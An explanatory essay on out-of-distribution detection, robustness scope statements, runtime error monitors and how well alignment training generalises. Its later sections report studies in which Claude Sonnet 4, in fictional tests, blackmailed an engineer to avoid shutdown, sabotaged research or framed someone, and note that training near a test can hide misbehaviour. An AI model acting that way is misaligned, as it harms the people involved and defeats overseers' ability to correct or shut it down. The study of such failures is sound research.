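Detection research mostly reports AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random OOD one. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) compares two common detection methods on 14 pairs of English datasets. The first, which they call calibration, flags a text when a classifier has low confidence in its answer. The second, density estimation, flags a text when a language model trained on the familiar texts assigns it a low probability. Twelve pairs had mainly a background shift, such as a change from film reviews to reviews of local businesses, and two had a semantic shift, meaning new classes.

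Density estimation won on 11 of the 12 background pairs. With one set of film reviews as the familiar data and another as the OOD data, it scored 97.9% against 66.2%. Calibration won on both semantic pairs, for example by 78.9% to 60.2% on news stories from unfamiliar categories. Two pairs are few, but there is a reason to expect the result. Arora and colleagues split a text's features into semantic ones, φ_s, which are related to the label, and background ones, φ_b, which are independent of it. If the two sets are also independent of each other, the background features cancel out of the classifier's probabilities:

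p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_s | y) p(y)

A classifier that has learned these probabilities perfectly does not become less confident when only the background changes. The language model's probability for the whole text depends on both sets of features, so a background change can lower it even when the label is just as clear.

Calibration's low scores on background shift are not always a fault. A classifier trained to label film reviews as positive or negative was 93.8% accurate on film reviews and 94.4% accurate on the business reviews. Its confidence barely distinguished the two sources (AUROC 57.5%). A perfect detector would have flagged every business review and so rejected answers that were nearly all correct.

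Density estimation also failed on some background shifts. When the phrase "and true is true" was appended five times to sentences in a reasoning task, its AUROC was 19.6%, far worse than guessing, because language models assign high probability to repeated text. A larger classifier matched density estimation on the one background pair where Arora and colleagues tried it, perhaps because it had learned some background features.

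Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) made a broader comparison in *Expecting The Unexpected*, using their BROAD benchmark. Three of the benchmark's five kinds of shift roughly match types named by Farquhar and Gal: new classes (complement), corruptions (transformed) and generated images (synthetic). The scores below are AUROC percentages for detectors attached to a single vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

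| Detector | New classes | Adversarial | Generated | Corrupted | Several known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 96 | 57 | 61 | 80 | 68 |
| DICE | 56 | 78 | 78 | 87 | 61 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89 | 86 | 72 | 96 | 26 |
| Ensemble | 95 | 83 | 78 | 93 | 73 |

ViM, which combines a network's internal features with its output scores, did little better than guessing on adversarial images, though a test on new classes alone would suggest that it needed little improvement. DICE had nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses, but it scored 74% on new classes with a ResNet-50, an older type of network, so these strengths depend on the network as well as the detector. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data, was the best of the four on corruptions but much worse than guessing on pictures with several known objects.

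The ensemble partly solves the problem. Guille-Escuret and colleagues modelled how several detectors' scores vary together on familiar images, then flagged any image with an unusual combination of scores. The ensemble averaged 84% across the five kinds, against 78% for the best single detector. With the ResNet-50, however, their best ensemble averaged 74% and the best single detector 72%. Combining methods can therefore improve average performance across the kinds, but the size of the gain depends on the network.

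A high score on new classes can also be misleading, because photographs of those classes often come from a different collection, with its own style and framing. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to avoid this problem. They drew 31,807 images in 637 new classes from the larger collection that ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes come from, and spent 26 hours checking classes and images by hand. They removed classes such as "viola", which people can hardly tell from "violin" in a photograph.

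They then compared these new objects with the familiar objects in unfamiliar styles from ImageNet-R, matching groups of images by their distance from the nearest ImageNet picture. At similar distances, recent detectors reacted more strongly to the change of style than to the new objects. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich didn't change the classifier's answer, but it lowered the picture's ranking by about 38% under the detector ViM and 40% under another, ReAct. Across nine detectors and 13 network architectures, the newer methods were barely better at finding new classes than the oldest and simplest one, which uses the classifier's highest class probability. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky conclude that much of the apparent progress on new classes came from something other than better detection of them.

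### What a classifier never learned

Cleaner test sets and clearer labels would expose these failures, but Li, Lu and colleagues argue that they would not fix them. A program that only has to tell cats from dogs needs features that differ between the two, perhaps ear shape, but not features that cats and dogs share and airplanes lack, such as fur. If part of an airplane resembles a pointed ear, the program may confidently answer "cat".

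Some detectors look for unusual internal features or low confidence in a classifier, but Li, Lu and colleagues point out that neither is the same as an input coming from a different distribution. A classifier can have low confidence on an ordinary photograph of two known objects and high confidence on an unfamiliar object.

In one experiment, they trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of new pictures from those classes correctly. They then showed it dogs, which it had never seen, and used the Mahalanobis distance to try to detect them. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The network could separate cats from vehicles without learning how cats differ from dogs, so the features it computed for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats.

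This objection would hold even if the terminology were unambiguous. If everyone agreed that this detector's only job was to flag new classes, the network would still fail to distinguish the dogs from cats. Li, Lu and colleagues cite Farquhar and Gal among critics who suggest that detection may need to be tailored to particular shifts, and they present their own criticism as more fundamental.

They may overstate how much this limits detectors in practice. ViM's 96% on BROAD's new classes shows that a classifier can learn features that happen to reveal many unfamiliar objects, and a network trained on many varied classes is more likely to have them. Li, Lu and colleagues accept that such training helps. But they also took features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, and used them to train a linear classifier on familiar and ImageNet-OOD images labelled as such. Its AUROC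 was still more than five points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, which seems too strong, since a more flexible classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot. The comparison is still demanding, because a real detector is never told in advance which images are unfamiliar.

Tailoring a detector to one set of new classes does not solve the problem either. Keeping only the 32 feature directions most useful for spotting ImageNet-OOD images improved detection of those images but worsened detection of two other OOD datasets. All three datasets were supposed to test the same kind of shift.

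Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to be uncertain about a collection of miscellaneous images. It improved detection of new classes in most of the paper's tests, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. With this training, the cat-and-dog program might detect more airplanes but misclassify more cartoon cats.

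## Stating what a robustness or safety claim covers

The abstract by Farquhar and Gal doesn't give the wording of their template, so the scope statement below is a derivation from their argument, and their own template may differ. It has five entries, shown here for a blur test of the tumour classifier:

- Training distribution: patches from Hospital A's slides, all in focus.
- Kind of shift: transformed-distributions, by blur only.
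- How the testers made the data: they applied five strengths of blur to labelled patches that they had kept out of training.
- Behaviour wanted: the correct label at the first four strengths, and abstention at the fifth, where pathologists can no longer read the patches.
- Shifts not tested: other hospitals, other stains, and cancers absent from the training data.

Readers can misinterpret a claim that leaves out an entry. A good score on blurred images means less if the model trained on blurred images, as models trained on LAION did. A detector that flags business reviews succeeds or fails depending on whether its users wanted the film-review classifier to label them. The last entry can never be complete, so it should name the shifts that a reader would otherwise assume the test had covered, such as the shift to Hospital B in the Hospital A example.

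Safety engineers already limit their claims in a similar way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. The safety case's claims hold only within an operational design domain, the set of conditions the developers intend the system to handle. The paper gives the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it even though the training images may include too few examples for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn some other European sign because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score.

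An operational design domain describes where the system has to work, and a scope statement records where someone has tested it. Comparing the two can show which parts of the domain are untested. If Hospital A intends to sell its classifier to other hospitals but has tested it only on blur, the safety case lacks evidence for most of the domain.

### The eagle over the runway

In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, Valentin (2022) doubts that such descriptions are adequate. Valentin considers a model that uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's position and angle relative to a runway. Suppose an image has an eagle in the top left corner, and no training image contained one. The training distribution could never have produced this image, yet we would expect the model to handle it well. Valentin calls "out-of-distribution"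 a misnomer for many applications, because it is generally unclear which distribution to check an input against.

One alternative is to describe the images the model should handle, such as approaches to a runway under a clear sky, between 300 and 3,000 feet, at least 20 minutes from dawn or dusk. Valentin objects that someone could always add another condition, and nothing indicates when the description is complete. Even a precise description guarantees little about performance, because no finite training set covers everything that fits it.

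The second objection barely weakens a scope statement, which limits what readers may infer from a test and does not promise that the model will perform well. The first is harder to rebut. A researcher can reasonably stop adding detail once the description covers the differences likely to affect the answer, but identifying those differences requires knowledge of the task, as it did with Corfield's irrelevant pixel.

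### Defining the problem by error

Guerin and colleagues would stop asking where an input came from and ask only whether the model gets it wrong. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs that it answers correctly:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true answer. They call the task of finding inputs outside this set out-of-model-scope detection. It is meant for runtime monitors, which are programs that reject a model's unsafe outputs before they can cause harm. A perfect monitor in this sense rejects every wrong answer and nothing else, so it accepts the eagle picture if the position estimate is right. Many other researchers have moved the same way, and Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a shift in OOD research from finding new classes towards finding failures.

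The new definition removes some of the ambiguity. When Guerin and colleagues brightened images from CIFAR-10, one level of brightening cut a network's accuracy by about 13% but left more than 80% of its answers correct. We have no obvious way to decide whether images at that level are OOD, but anyone with the labels can see which answers were wrong.

Farquhar and Gal also tested whether a good OOD score can mislead people about safety. They simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every image from the OOD set and accepts every image from the familiar one. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine OOD sets (three with new classes, three with changes such as blur, and three with adversarial attacks) and ran each pair with two networks. Even with new classes, the detector caught a median of below 93% of the network's errors. It caught a smaller share with the altered and adversarial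 images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The detector missed only errors on familiar images, which it accepts by design. As a hypothetical example, suppose the cat-and-dog program sees 10,000 cats and dogs, is 90% accurate on these animals, and also sees 10,000 airplanes. It makes 1,000 errors on the animals and 10,000 on the airplanes, so a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 11,000 errors, or 91%. With only 1,000 airplanes, the same detector catches 1,000 of 2,000 errors, or 50%.

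This arithmetic is also a reason not to rely on error alone. The share of errors that a monitor catches depends on the mix of inputs, so anyone reporting that share still has to describe the test data. Guerin and colleagues themselves recommend including OOD data when testing how well monitors catch errors.

Guerin and colleagues' comparison of six real monitors is a better argument for the change. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which rejects inputs whose internal features fall outside the range found in training, caught the most errors by a clear margin. It had no such lead when they scored the monitors on catching OOD images, so a developer choosing by OOD score could have passed it over. They also found that leaving the network's own mistakes out of the data used to fit this monitor raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in wrongly rejected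 answers.

But nobody knows which answers are wrong while the system is in use. A monitor has to estimate this, mostly with the same methods that OOD researchers use, so Li, Lu and colleagues' objection about features a classifier never learned still applies. The origin of an input, however, is sometimes recorded. For example, Hospital A knows which slides came from Hospital B before the classifier processes them.

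Two classifiers with the same training data and the same accuracy can fail on different patches, so retraining can change the scope of a claim. Valentin's own definition partly deals with this by considering many models that developers might train with different random seeds, samples of the data or architectures. An input is in-distribution if it has a true answer, the models give similar answers, and their uncertainty estimates are reliable. One model's lucky success is therefore not enough. However, the models can agree and still be wrong. Valentin notes that linear models trained repeatedly on the same data will generally agree even on inputs very far from it.

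Roboticists at Stanford use both approaches. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, distinguish distribution shift, which helps explain changes in averages such as accuracy, from a model's "domain of competence", where people can trust its individual predictions. A model can fail on a rare input even if the distribution has not changed. They add that competence depends on the model's use. For a delivery drone, the measure could be how well it lands, so a vision error that does not affect the landing would matter little. This division seems sensible because developers can use errors, weighted by their consequences, to decide what a monitor should catch, and the origin of the test data to decide how far to trust the monitor's score.

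### Alignment training that carries over, and training that does not

Developers who train a language model to behave well also need to know how far the result extends. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time across three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

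They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI does not take the harmful option. The rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples included more ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits.

They then tried conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. This also brought the rate to about 1%, using 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 85 million. The resulting model had the best overall score on an older version of the audits.

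These experiments came more than three years after Farquhar and Gal's paper, so applying a scope statement to them is not their idea. For the advice training, it might read:

- Training distribution: Claude Sonnet 4's earlier training, plus 3 million tokens of AI-written conversations about users' dilemmas.
- Kind of shift: closest to related-distributions. The ethical questions are similar, but in the tests the AI faces the dilemma itself and can act on it with software tools.
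- How the testers made the data: they used fictional scenarios designed to tempt the model, along with automated audits.
- Behaviour wanted: declining the harmful option.
- Shifts not tested: harmful situations outside these tests and, in any systematic way, larger models.

The first method's entry under "kind of shift" would be "very little (new scenarios with the same structure)". Both methods reached about 1%, and this entry is the main difference between them. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training so close to a test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

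The quality of the advice mattered as well as the kind of shift. To make the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate was 19%, only slightly below the original 22%, so the advice conversations helped much more with the rewritten responses.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is on the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally. The remark fits the dilemma training better than the advice training, but it is compatible with both, since "often" allows exceptions.

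Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported more success in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, public benchmarks could already measure these problems, which may make them easier to fix than the ones Lindsey had in mind. The success on larger models is also weak evidence about unfamiliar situations, because changing the model does not shift the test data.

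### When outsiders cannot see the training data

The first entry is the hardest to fill in for large language models. They learn in stages, first from a vast collection of text and then from smaller sets of examples and exercises, so a test can resemble the data from one stage but not another. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chats in which the model had no software tools, and the blackmail test was unlike them. But Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned about AIs from science fiction. In a version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which supports their explanation. If they are right, the blackmail test was OOD for the safety training but resembled some of the text from the first stage.

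They could at least rule out that their models had read about the blackmail test during that first stage, because Anthropic completed that stage before publishing the scenario. Outsiders often have to trust such assurances. Researchers could search LAION for damaged images because they had access to the collection, but they can't search a company's private one. They can write a new test after a model's training ends, so the model can't have learned those exact questions, but its training data may still have included very similar ones.

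In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI result. OpenAI had trained models on realistic scenarios to encourage traits such as truthfulness, and found improvements on several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien did not know the details of OpenAI's scenarios or training data, so they built their own. Their version worked on one model, GPT-OSS-20B, even in subject areas they had left out of the training. It worked much less well on other models, perhaps because the data were not good enough for those models or because newer models had less room to improve. The omitted areas were new relative to the added training, but they may not have been new to GPT-OSS-20B.

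Defining the problem by error is most useful here because counting errors requires only the model's answers and the correct ones. But a good score could come from an ability that will carry over to new situations or from material the model has already seen, and the error count can't distinguish between them. Outsiders can still describe any training data they added and say when they wrote the test, but the accurate entry for the rest of the training distribution is "unknown".
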